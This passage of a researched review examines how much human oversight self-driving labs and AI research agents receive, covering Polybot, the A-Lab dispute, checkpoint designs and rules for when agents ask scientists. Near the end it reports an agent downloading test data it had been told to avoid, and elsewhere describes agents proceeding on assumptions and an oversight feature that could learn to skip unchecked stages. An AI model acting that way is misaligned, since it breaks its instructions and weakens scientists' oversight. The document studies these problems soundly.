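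Polybot was testing polymers that conduct both ions and electrons and could be useful in wearable electronics. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *“AI adviser” accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*, the robots deposited each polymer on a surface, built transistors from it and measured how well the transistors moved and stored charge. Polybot's algorithms varied the solution's concentration, the deposition temperature and speed, and features of the surface.

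The advisor is a separate algorithm that supervises the ones choosing the experiments. It tracks the campaign's progress, analyses the data as they arrive and compares how well the different algorithms are doing. The scientists see the trends it finds on a live feed. They also receive prompts, which they can ignore. In Dailing's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* (2025), Jie Xu says that a decline in performance triggers a prompt asking whether the researchers want to switch strategy, refine the range of designs or make some other change.

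The scientists made two changes during the campaign. When improvements began to shrink, the advisor suggested a different algorithm for choosing experiments. The scientists agreed, and the transistors' performance rose significantly. The advisor's analysis also showed that deposition speed had contributed most to the gains so far, so the scientists widened the range of speeds, and performance rose again.

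The team finished after 64 experiments, though there were more than 4,300 possible combinations. Dailing reports a 150 percent increase in performance over polymers made with the best previous technique. The scientists then examined ten representative samples with X-rays and other methods. They found that the better materials had thinner fibres and wider spaces between their layers, and that the polymer crystallises in two distinct structures.

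The wider range of speeds is the better argument for calling a scientist. Polybot could not have tested a speed outside its permitted range at any value of κ, so someone had to change the range. The switch of algorithms is a less clear case, because software could have made it automatically. But it shows the danger of a careless stopping rule, since a campaign set to end when gains shrank might have ended just before they resumed.

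Without a comparison arm, the study can't show how much the advisor or the scientists contributed. The 150 percent figure compares a whole new process with an old one. The number of experiments is also weak evidence, because no laboratory would have tested all 4,300 combinations. Performance might have recovered without the switch, or scientists looking at the raw data might have widened the range without a prompt. To find out, the team would need to repeat the search with no advisor, with an advisor whose suggestions take effect automatically, and with scientists who see the data but get no suggestions. Repeating it on a simulator would be cheaper than making hundreds of transistors.

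One campaign also can't show when the advisor should have called a scientist but didn't. The trigger Jie Xu describes depends on performance. A sample that performed normally but had a strange structure would not set it off, even though a scientist might find it the most interesting of the 64. Henry Chan, another of the study's lead researchers, told Dailing that the interaction is still "mostly one-way", from the advisor to the people. Chan's team wants later versions to learn from what the scientists do.

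### Experiments with and without expert input

The clearest comparison comes from chip manufacturing. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, turned the design of one manufacturing step into a game on a simulator. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide with plasma. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, plus another $1,000 for each batch of recipes. Six process engineers with doctorates played, and the best reached the target for $105,000.

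Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms then played 100 times each with no prior knowledge. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues stopped attempts once they cost more than the engineer's, but let one continue out of interest, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

The result changed when Kanarik and colleagues had the engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. They tested five handover points. With the earliest handover, most runs still cost more than the engineer working alone. With the third, the best algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, about half the engineer's cost. Later handovers were more expensive again because the engineer's extra experiments added expense without helping the algorithm much. The engineer was good at finding a promising region, and the algorithm was better at meeting six tight specifications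 at once.

The engineer had also supplied a narrower search range. A random recipe had a 0.27 percent chance of meeting the target within that range, compared with 0.003 percent in the full range, so the narrowing probably accounts for part of the benefit. The best handover point was clear only afterwards, and Kanarik and colleagues, who work for the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, say that identifying it in advance remains an open problem.

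Their study also suggests that an expert who is watching may intervene too often. In 95 percent of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings at a time so that they could explain the outcome. The algorithms changed many at once without explanation, and sometimes tested recipes that looked like a waste of money. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to resist stepping in, because doing so could raise costs. This makes it harder for a human on the loop to know when to intervene, since a sensible exploratory experiment and a real mistake can look alike.

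Chemists show a similar early advantage. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reviews a contest in which 50 expert chemists and a Bayesian optimiser each tried to maximise the yield of the same reaction, using stored experimental data. The chemists were ahead on average for the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

All this seems to favour asking experts early and then leaving the machine alone, provided their advice is good. In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) recruited four battery specialists for four electrolyte-design problems, two involving familiar materials and two involving new classes of material. The specialists' own choices beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation on one of the familiar problems but were worse than random on the new materials. On the new materials, earlier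 methods that relied heavily on expert advice struggled to find good designs, whereas a method that relied on it less did about as well as using no advice.

This study is small, and the specialists judged 50 random designs before the search began. During the search, the algorithms used a statistical model of those judgements instead of live advice. The result still casts doubt on the idea that scientists should provide the direction, since people most want direction when the material is new.

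The usefulness of a language model's advice also depends on its quality. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested each of four language models with full, partial, no, and deliberately reversed background knowledge about a battery-design problem. Accurate knowledge improved the search with all four models, but the same model could help or harm depending on the knowledge it received.

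Even correct knowledge can make a search worse. Weichert and colleagues wanted to make a plastic for food packaging from new and recycled polypropylene, a filler and a toughening additive. Engineers working by hand made 25 mixtures, two of which met the requirements for stiffness and toughness. The researchers then tried to do better with Bayesian optimisation, giving it everything the company knew, including old experiments and the manufacturers' data sheets.

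This turned a problem with four ingredients into one with 11 variables, and the model had only 50 past experiments to learn from. The first attempt failed completely, because no past mixture had met both requirements and the software could find no candidate likely to do so. The researchers relaxed the requirements, and later changed the objective, but each of these attempts met the toughness requirement only once. When they finally dropped the data sheets and kept just the proportions of the four ingredients, the search found ten mixtures that met both requirements.

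Weichert and colleagues never made the ten mixtures, however. They tested the software's proposals on a second statistical model that predicted each plastic's properties, and they replaced that model too before the successful attempt. The old model could hardly predict high toughness except for mixtures close to three known ones, so it may have scored good proposals as failures. The best of the ten was also predicted to flow slightly less well than the engineers' best mixture, with a melt flow rate of 6.13 grams per ten minutes against 6.65. The target was 10. The case is better evidence of how expert knowledge can damage a search than of how far software can outperform engineers.

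### Deciding when to ask

If advice can help or harm, the software needs a way to decide when to ask for it and how much weight to give it. Adachi and colleagues' system asks in every round. It offers the expert two candidate experiments, one from the ordinary scoring rule and one that also reflects the expert's earlier choices, and shows which variables matter most to each. The expert picks one, and the system gives these preferences less weight as data accumulate.

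Xu and colleagues consult the expert less often. Their algorithm also generates an ordinary candidate and an expert-influenced one, but it considers the second only if that candidate could plausibly match the best result available and its outcome is uncertain enough to be worth testing. It then requests a verdict, accept or reject, only when it can't confidently predict the expert's answer. A verdict takes the expert between a few seconds and several minutes, whereas building and testing a battery cell takes at least a week.

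This design mathematically guarantees that requests to the expert become ever rarer and that even deliberately bad advice won't slow the long-run rate at which the search improves. Bad advice can still increase the search's total shortfall, whose upper limit is (2 + η)/4 times as high as without advice, where η is the initial trust in the expert. With the default η of 3, the limit is 1.25 times as high.

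Such guarantees are weaker in a short campaign. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) offers a similar guarantee but states that it is asymptotic, meaning it holds as the number of experiments grows without limit. A laboratory limited to 25 plastics or 64 transistors might finish its experiments before the effect of bad advice has faded.

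The guarantee of ever fewer requests becomes a drawback if the expert's views change. Xu and colleagues assume that the expert's knowledge stays the same throughout, so the algorithm stops asking once it can predict the expert's answers. But a scientist who follows the results may learn from them and come to disagree with their earlier answers, which the algorithm would go on using without checking. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge can change, and tried discarding old answers, but saw no significant improvement. However, their specialists had given their answers in advance, so the main experiments could not show what someone learns while the experiments are running.

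Scientists can learn from such a campaign if someone extracts the lessons for them. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers used a self-driving laboratory's data to derive a rule for growing thin films of gallium oxide. A person then followed the rule by hand, adjusting four settings one after another, and after 58 runs nearly matched the best film the optimiser found. A skilled experimenter might have come close without the rule, but this person could at least explain why each setting came next.

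## When interpreting the data was delegated: the A-Lab dispute

Software that picks the next experiment generally treats the last result as correct, but a person or a program must first decide what that result was. At the A-Lab, the Berkeley laboratory that makes inorganic powders, programs usually made that decision. In late 2023, outside chemists began to argue that the programs had often been wrong. The dispute is a good test of whether interpreting a measurement can be a routine decision.

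### What the A-Lab did by itself

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, described the laboratory in Nature. It had a list of 58 target compounds and worked through the same loop for each:

1. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposed a temperature.
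2. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and ground up the product.
3. An instrument scanned the product with X-rays for eight minutes.
4. Two programs identified the compounds in the product and estimated how much of each it contained.
5. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another algorithm used the results to devise a new recipe.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals. A screening program kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and that did not appear in a handbook or a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 146 that would also survive in air, the researchers chose 58 for which they could easily get the starting powders. They also loaded the powders, cleaned the sample holders, and analysed X-ray patterns by hand when the automated analysis matched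 them poorly.

The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. Szymanski and colleagues reported that it had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71 percent. They believed that nobody had previously reported making 52 of the targets.

### Why one pattern can fit two structures

In a crystal, a small arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction. X-rays that strike a crystalline powder scatter strongly at certain angles, and a detector records these as peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where.

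Software can calculate the diffraction pattern that any proposed structure would produce. In Rietveld refinement, it then adjusts details such as the structure's dimensions until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. Identifying a structure from a measured pattern is harder, because different structures can produce the same pattern, and in a mixture one compound's peaks may hide another's.

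The A-Lab's first program ran 100 slightly different versions of a neural network and used the share that agreed on an answer as its confidence in that answer. A second program checked the answer by refinement. But the versions can all agree on a wrong answer if the list of candidates they learned from lacked the right one.

Most of the trouble involved compounds in which two metals can occupy similar positions. In an ordered crystal each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the two share the same positions at random. Ordering may add peaks to the X-ray diffraction pattern or change the heights of existing ones. But if the two metals have similar numbers of electrons, they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals produce almost identical patterns.

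The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the usual calculations can't handle a position that is partly magnesium and partly nickel. A compound that chemists have long known in disordered form can therefore appear there as an ordered one that nobody has made.

One target, Mg3NiO4, shows how a chemist can tell the difference. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the predicted ordered crystal should produce a peak near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern had none. The sample's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Magnesium oxide's is 4.214 and nickel oxide's is 4.172, so a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three of magnesium should have a width of about 4.203. The sample had the right ingredients in the right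 proportions, but it was almost certainly a disordered mixture of a kind chemists had studied for years.

### The critique

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised the problem on X soon after the Nature article appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a fuller analysis, which became the article by Leeman and colleagues. They examined 43 products: the original 41 and two more that the A-Lab's staff obtained by regrinding and reheating failed samples. They had no access to the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs.

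They counted errors in the 36 products that the A-Lab had rated as more than half target, and found at least one in 35 of them. Many had more than one:

- In 24 cases the target was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed that the sample was ordered.
- In 18 cases the calculated pattern matched the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
- In eight cases the structure used for the match was not the one predicted. The A-Lab's team had often substituted a disordered version.
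- In three cases the compound was already in the literature as described.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that it had made three of its targets, or 5 percent, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Five of the other products were close relatives of Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

The critics worked from reconstructed data that were worse than the originals, did not refine every pattern themselves, and don't claim that their own identifications are final. But a claim of discovery has to rule out known compounds, so the critics only need to show that known compounds explain the data about as well.

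The eight substituted structures reflected human decisions, not just a machine misreading its data. When an automated match was poor and the team suspected disorder, people tried a disordered version of the target by hand and counted the result as a success if it fitted. They had decided that disorder didn't affect whether the A-Lab had made its target, but it mattered a great deal to whether the target was new, and the novelty claim remained unchanged.

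Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". This is a fair defence of a demonstration, but it doesn't help a chemist decide whether a compound in the article is real.

### What the correction changed

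Nature published a correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In the *Author Correction*, the A-Lab's team wrote that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They had also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers had assessed that work. The article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

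| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57, because one was in the training data |
| Compounds made | 41 | 36, with another four inconclusive |
| Success rate | 71 percent | 63 percent |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37 percent of 355 | 30 percent of 353 |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 of 58 | Same or closely related compositions reported for many |

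The last row shows the largest concession. The success rate fell only modestly, and the description of the loop of robots, X-rays and new recipes still stands. However, a one-sentence summary in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article still makes the old claim, crediting the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

Szymanski and colleagues still count 36 targets that the A-Lab made, while their critics count three. Much of the gap comes from how they define success. Szymanski and colleagues accept either an ordered or a disordered version of the target, but their critics argue that these are different materials because disorder can change how a compound conducts electricity or responds to a magnet.

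Part of the disagreement is about the data. For the target Ba2ZrSnO6, Leeman and colleagues matched the pattern with a mixture of four known compounds, two of them leftover starting materials. The disordered version of the target made up only 21 percent of that mixture, well below the A-Lab's own threshold. The correction responds generally that for each of the 36 successes, no satisfactory match is possible without the target. But the re-analysis used the original X-ray scans, so it can't settle cases where this kind of scan doesn't distinguish between the possible matches. Leeman and colleagues had also asked for measurements of the samples' chemical composition.

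### Who could have caught the errors

A chemist could have questioned many of the targets before the robots started. The list had only 58 formulas to look up, and the earlier reports mentioned in the corrected article already existed.

During the run, people had less chance to catch a wrong structure. The A-Lab referred a pattern to a person when the automated match was poor, but a wrong structure can match very well. A missing small peak may refute a claim of ordering while barely affecting the overall score. For one compound, MgV4Cu3O14, even an expert looking at the data could not have told whether the structure was ordered, because the peak that would have shown it lies at 9.3 degrees and the scans began at 10.

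The best opportunity to check the results came after the run. Checking every pattern by hand would have slowed the laboratory, but checking the 41 reported successes was a much smaller job, and nearly five months passed between the article's submission and its acceptance. The team had the patterns, the authority to change the conclusions and evidently the skill, because they later did the analysis for the correction. Their procedure didn't require that analysis before they reported a success. Nature's reviewers also missed the problem. Palgrave found it from the published graphs, which is a strong argument for publishing them.

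Identifying the product could be considered a routine decision. The A-Lab did it about 21 times a day, within limits that people had set. When the only question was which recipe to try next, many mistakes would have wasted just another crucible of powder. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the software is generally reliable at identifying a sample's main component, which is what the loop requires.

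Two kinds of mistake would have been harder to undo. The A-Lab stored 88 observed reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer. If the product of a stored reaction was misidentified, the A-Lab could rule out a good recipe without testing it. A false success was worse, because the A-Lab stopped working on a target once it appeared to have made it, so no later experiment in the loop would expose the error. The same identification then went into the article as evidence of a discovery. Although the software had done nothing different, the identification no longer met the definition of a routine decision by that point.

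### What the laboratory's people do now

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in mid-2026. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People improve the machines, set the direction of the research and decide what to test next. If a rack jams or a powder runs out at night and the robots can't recover, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault.

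That gives people real authority over the equipment, but it would not have helped in 2023, because misidentifying a compound doesn't cause an equipment fault. Ceder sees a different benefit in the speed. He told the magazine that people who wait three months for an answer lose interest, while those who get one quickly stay engaged and ask different questions.

Several of the same researchers have built a tool for interpreting X-ray patterns that addresses the critics' main complaint. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes software that tries combinations of up to five known structures and keeps every combination that matches well. It ranks them and groups structures whose patterns are nearly identical. If several explanations remain, a human expert or a further measurement decides between them. Having several good matches is a better reason to consult an expert than having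 a poor match, because a wrong answer can also match well.

Dara still leaves people to determine which atoms occupy which positions, the question at the centre of the dispute. Fei and colleagues say the software is not meant for this task, which needs expert knowledge. They also consider it impractical for people to analyse every pattern at current speeds, so the benefit depends on how many ambiguous cases the software produces and whether anyone has time to review them. The problem is not limited to Berkeley. In the November 2025 seminar *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) said that prediction tools still often misidentify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones.

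### A yeast laboratory that delegated more

Testing rival explanations is an old idea in this field. King recalls that the robot scientist Adam worked with competing hypotheses about yeast genes and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. The A-Lab, by contrast, mostly checked whether its target was present.

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now let a machine make a wider range of decisions than the A-Lab did. Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, describes an updated version of Eve, Adam's successor, that uses language models and automated reasoning. The researchers supplied the yeast's genome, its metabolism and earlier studies. The system picked out promising biological questions, recommended experiments, evaluated the results and revised its conclusions. People still set the research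 priorities, judge the wider significance of the findings and provide ethical oversight. The university's announcement describes even the cycle of forming and testing hypotheses as routine.

That description is more defensible than it sounds, because the next experiment can contradict what a bad hypothesis about yeast predicts. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) reports that logical rules and experimental constraints guided the language models. Automated equipment tested the hypotheses by growing cells and measuring the small molecules in them.

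But a program also evaluated those measurements, so the A-Lab's weak point remains. Manual experiments confirmed Adam's conclusions, whereas the Chalmers announcement mentions no repeat by hand or by another laboratory. Brunnsåker and colleagues, however, store every hypothesis, experiment and result in a database with a controlled vocabulary. A biologist with access to it could look for mistakes much more easily than Palgrave could with published graphs.

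## Where research agents stop for a scientist's decision

Robotic laboratories have to wait for furnaces to heat and cells to grow, which gives people some time to look at the results. Research agents that work only in software have few such delays, and some can turn a dataset into a finished paper in under half an hour. Scientists therefore depend on checkpoints, where the system pauses for them to approve, change or stop the work. Designers have to decide where to put the checkpoints and whether to let the agent add its own.

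### Four arrangements

Emami and colleagues group research agents by the main way scientists give them feedback, though a system can offer more than one.

| Arrangement | Example | What the scientist can change | What the scientist can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the finished product | AI Scientist-v2, which writes machine-learning papers | The question at the start, and whether to use the result | Anything in between, except by starting again |
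| Approving between phases | Denario, which keeps each phase's inputs and outputs in editable text files | The material that the next phase will use | Choices within a phase, until it ends |
| Correcting the plan | Organa, a robotic assistant for chemists | The proposed steps, before any of them run | Choices that come up only once the work has begun |
| Interrupting at any time | FreePhDLabor, which writes a scientist's corrections into its memory | Anything the agent has yet to do | Time already spent, or a problem that nobody notices |

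Judging the finished product is the most common arrangement, followed by approval between phases. Fewer systems let scientists correct the plan, and only a handful let them interrupt at any time.

The most common arrangement gives the scientist the least control. If a paper rests on a badly chosen dataset, the scientist can only reject the paper or run the agent again with a clearer question. Scientists have the most control when they can interrupt the agent at any time, but only if they are watching. The Toronto researcher could have interrupted but never did. The alternative to constant watching is an agent that pauses when it needs help.

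Some systems mix these arrangements. *MatHarness* (2026) presents an agent for computational materials science. In its case study, people gave nine approvals at decision forks and also stepped in on purely technical matters, such as which hardware to use for calculations of different sizes. The agent stores these interventions in the same record as its own actions, so a reader can later trace which conclusions depended on a human decision.

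### Whether agents know when to ask

Emami and colleagues tested this under three conditions on ten tasks from AstaBench, a set of tests for research agents. Each task ran from an idea to a written report. The agent used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

| Condition | Questions across the ten tasks | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| No means of asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| Able to ask, with encouragement to do so | 1 | 0.36 |
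| Under instructions to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The agent almost never asked questions when asking was optional. When it lacked something critical, it tended to make an assumption and carry on. Even when it had to ask, only 4 percent of its questions sought a correction. About 71 percent invited the scientist to assess its work, and the other 25 percent sought guidance, such as which of several options the scientist preferred.

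No scientist answered the agent's questions, so the falling scores don't show that questions make research worse. Each of the 92 times the agent stopped, it received only an automatic message telling it to continue. The experiment therefore measures the drawbacks of asking without any of the benefits. A scientist's answers might or might not have raised the score well above 0.39. The sample is also small, and the drop from 0.39 to 0.36, with a single question in ten tasks, could easily be chance. The number of questions is more informative than the scores, though it comes from one model that newer models have since outperformed.

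In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents real answers at different points in a task. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the expected number of actions, then counted how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

On short tasks that required various software tools, agents succeeded 80 percent of the time when they were given the goal at the start and 40 percent of the time when they were never given it. Agents given the goal 10 percent of the way through the task succeeded 78 percent of the time, but those given it 30 percent of the way through succeeded only 50 percent of the time. From 70 percent onward, providing the goal made no difference. Information about inputs, such as which data source to use, helped less when given at the start, but its benefit declined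 more slowly with delay.

These results support a checkpoint on the purpose of the work before it begins. Later correction may still help, since the steep decline appeared only on those short tasks. When agents repaired software, learning the goal at the 90 percent mark still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. On simulated office work, the timing made no clear difference. None of the tasks was scientific research.

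Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether and when to ask questions, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 percent of the way through a session and Claude halfway through. All three models now have successors, but the spread suggests that a laboratory can't assume an agent will ask just because it can. A designer can avoid this problem by setting the checkpoints in advance.

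### Handing back the choice of hypothesis

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, put the checkpoint between one hypothesis and the next. Their system analyses data and can't run physical experiments. It works in rounds:

1. An agent proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it. The scientist can accept one, edit it, request new ones or write a different one, and can add instructions such as a ban on causal language.
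2. A "director" agent tests the chosen hypothesis by sending tasks to other agents, which write code, analyse data or search the literature. It has a limit, usually 10 or 25 tasks, and may stop early.
3. The system writes a report, adds the findings to a running summary and waits for the scientist.

Before choosing, the scientist can also question an audit agent, a separate AI program that searches the stored record of the work. In a study of home insurance in Florida, an economist chose the hypothesis for each of six rounds, and the system carried out 25 tasks per round.

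The scientists who used the system said they had real work to do at these checkpoints. The economist had to keep correcting the agent because it drifted from describing the data to claiming causes. An astronomer spent the early rounds deciding whether to pick out nearby galaxies or estimate every galaxy's distance, and also found that leaving the agent alone between checkpoints reduced approval fatigue. A computational biologist compared the experience to supervising a graduate student early in training, which is close to what defenders of delegation have in mind.

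The weakness of this design is that a scientific choice can go unnoticed within a round. In the biologist's study, the agent had to identify families of related genes and grouped them by the first letters of their names. It put all the genes whose names begin with "CD" into one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. The mistake was discovered only in a later audit. A biologist could have rejected the method immediately, but the system treated it as a detail of the analysis and did not stop.

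Queen and colleagues also compared a steered run with an unsteered one. The task was to predict how changes to a protein's amino acids affect its function, using 217 sets of laboratory measurements. The score was the rank correlation between predictions and measurements, which is 1 when the two put every protein variant in the same order.

The steered run reached a median correlation of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the unsteered run, and did better on 134 of the 217 sets. The expert had directed the agent to learn directly from the measured effects of mutations, whereas the unsteered agent combined the scores of existing prediction programs. A scientist working "at a higher level" should be able to make this kind of change in approach.

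However, one expert steered one run. The difference is statistically significant across the sets of measurements, but it doesn't show how another expert, or the same expert on another day, would have done. The steered run also had a larger budget and used a stronger model to write its code in most rounds. In the same study, a simpler coding agent scored 0.505 with the weaker model and 0.530 with the stronger one. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the steered and unsteered runs, but it is not statistically significant. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the improvement to steering alone.

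### Two decision gates in economics

In *HLER* (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a system that leaves two decisions to the researcher. The system inspects a dataset and proposes questions, and the researcher picks one or asks for a new list. The system then runs the statistical analysis and writes, reviews and revises a paper, and the researcher decides whether it is fit to publish. A run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs about a dollar.

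Zhu and Wang ran the system 14 times on three datasets, and 12 runs produced a complete paper. Of the 79 questions the system proposed, 69 (87 percent) were feasible with the available data and methods. When the same model was given only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, 34 of its 82 questions (41 percent) were feasible. The average review score rose from 4.8 out of 10 for first drafts to 6.3 for final ones.

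None of these results measures the value of the two gates, because every run had both. Feasibility improved before any researcher chose a question, because the model had information about the data. As Zhu and Wang point out, the review scores are also weak evidence because the same language model wrote and reviewed the papers. *Agon* (2026), a paper on another research system, cites the study of NORA, the geographical research agent, in which language models gave the agent's papers an average score of 7.73 and human experts gave the same papers 6.01.

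Zhu and Wang's main example also shows that serious problems can go unnoticed between the gates. The researcher chose to ask whether education reduces "the occupational gender gap among rural women in China". Answering that requires comparing women with men, but the main analysis, as Zhu and Wang describe it, relates people's education to their type of job, and they mention no such comparison. The researcher approved the question before the analysis existed, and the automatic reviewer's reported concerns did not include this mismatch.

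A researcher who controls the publication gate could run the system on dozens of questions and publish only the paper with a statistically significant result, which Zhu and Wang call automated p-hacking. The system records the questions the researcher passed over, so an outsider could detect the p-hacking if the researcher shared the record.

### How many checkpoints

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested different sets of checkpoints on the same agent, which goes from an idea to a paper in 23 stages. The agent ran on ten machine-learning topics in each of seven modes. Not every run produced a valid paper, so the table below counts acceptable papers out of all ten topics.

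| Where the system stopped | Checkpoints | Acceptable papers | Average quality of valid papers, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three points before the experiment | 3 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Three points after the experiment | 3 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Literature, experiment design and final review | 3 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Six important decisions before and after the experiment | 6 | 7 | 7.27 |
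| Every boundary between phases | 8 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 5 | 5.19 |

Six well-chosen checkpoints worked better than 23. Guidance before the experiment made the designs practical, in one case by cutting 240 experimental conditions to 60. Guidance after the experiment kept the claims within the evidence but could not supply evidence the experiment had not produced.

For example, the early guidance mattered on a topic where the agent had to compare several ways of estimating how well a statistical model will perform on new data. Without human input, all eight methods it tested showed zero bias, so there was nothing to compare. The paper still passed the automatic check for invented numbers, because the zeros were real measurements. In the mode with six checkpoints, the guidance included an instruction to check whether the methods gave different results, and the final paper reported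 real differences.

The advantage of six checkpoints over 23 is uncertain. Liu, Qiu and colleagues attribute it to noise added by approvals at unimportant stages. But the system received the same guidance wherever two modes shared a checkpoint, and it is hard to see why extra approvals would make a paper worse. Luck may have played a part. When they ran the fully automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best paper, its average score rose to 5.62, above the score for stopping at every stage. They also count the interventions inconsistently, giving 6 and 23 in one place and 19 and 29 in another.

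The experts' interventions were also scripted rather than live, and came at predetermined stages, as *Agon* points out. The experiment can suggest where good advice helps most, but it can't show whether a busy scientist would give it at the sixth checkpoint, let alone the twenty-third.

### A simple rule for when to ask

A checkpoint is worth having if it prevents more loss than it causes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a calculation. The agent estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer to a question than by acting now, and it asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions.

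Shoppers usually know what they want, but a scientist may not know whether an agent's choice is right. A rule for research should allow for that. The following one is only an illustration:

ask if p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent is wrong, q is the chance that the scientist would catch the error, L is the time the error would waste and c is the time an interruption takes. Suppose that p is 0.1, L is 40 hours and c is half an hour. If the scientist would catch half of such errors, asking saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 hours on average, four times as long as the interruption takes. If the scientist would catch only one in ten, asking saves 0.4 hours, which is less than the interruption takes. Asking breaks even when q is 0.125, or one error in eight.

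Under this rule, routine decisions seldom justify a checkpoint. If an error would waste only one hour, asking saves at most 0.1 hours, even when the scientist catches every mistake. The 92 questions in Emami and colleagues' experiment could not have saved any time, because an automatic message answered them and could not catch mistakes, so q was zero.

The rule leaves out several things. Hours are a poor measure of the harm from a false result that other scientists go on to use. A scientist may also overrule a correct choice, as the battery specialists' poor picks among unfamiliar materials suggest. And the agent has to estimate p, although agents often fail to detect their own mistakes.

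A designer can avoid estimating p by giving the agent a fixed budget of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated customers in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. Agents limited to one to three questions earned 86 to 94 percent as much task reward as they did with unlimited questions. The burden on the user's attention fell by 36 to 73 percent, on a measure that gives extra weight to questions that are hard to read or unnecessary.

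Budgets reduced the attention cost much less in a separate test, where agents searched for the answer to a research question. It fell only from 19.0 to 16.0 on a 100-point scale, while the reward fell from 32.7 to 29.6. The simulated user held up to 20 clues and gave them out one at a time, so more of the agents' questions were probably necessary. Scientific work may resemble this test more than customer service.

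Liu, Qiu and colleagues also offer a feature called "SmartPause", which was not among the seven modes they compared. It stops the agent when its estimated uncertainty is high, and adjusts the threshold to the researcher's past behaviour. It pauses more often at stages where the researcher has frequently overruled the agent, and lets the agent proceed at stages where the researcher has nearly always approved. This works well if the approvals mean that the agent was right. But they could also mean that the researcher approved without looking, and SmartPause would then learn to let the agent proceed at the stages where nobody was checking its work.

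## What scientists are shown, and whether they can check it

A scientist who reviews work carefully before approving it still depends on what they are shown. Usually this is a report of a few pages, with a question, a method and a result. The report is based on the research trace, which is the stored record of the system's actions, code, data and intermediate results. The report is short enough to read, but many mistakes are visible only in the trace.

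### What a report leaves out

DiscoveryAgent, which returns the choice of hypothesis to the scientist, keeps an unusually full trace. For every task its director agent assigns, it saves the agents' conversations, the results so far, the running report and the settings. It also saves the candidate hypotheses the scientist chose from, and every version of the code, labelled by round and task.

This helped during the system's unsteered work on proteins, when it downloaded test data that it had instructions to avoid. An audit agent found the round where this happened. Queen and colleagues then restored the record from the end of Round 5, tightened the restrictions and resumed at Round 6, so they lost only the contaminated part of the work.

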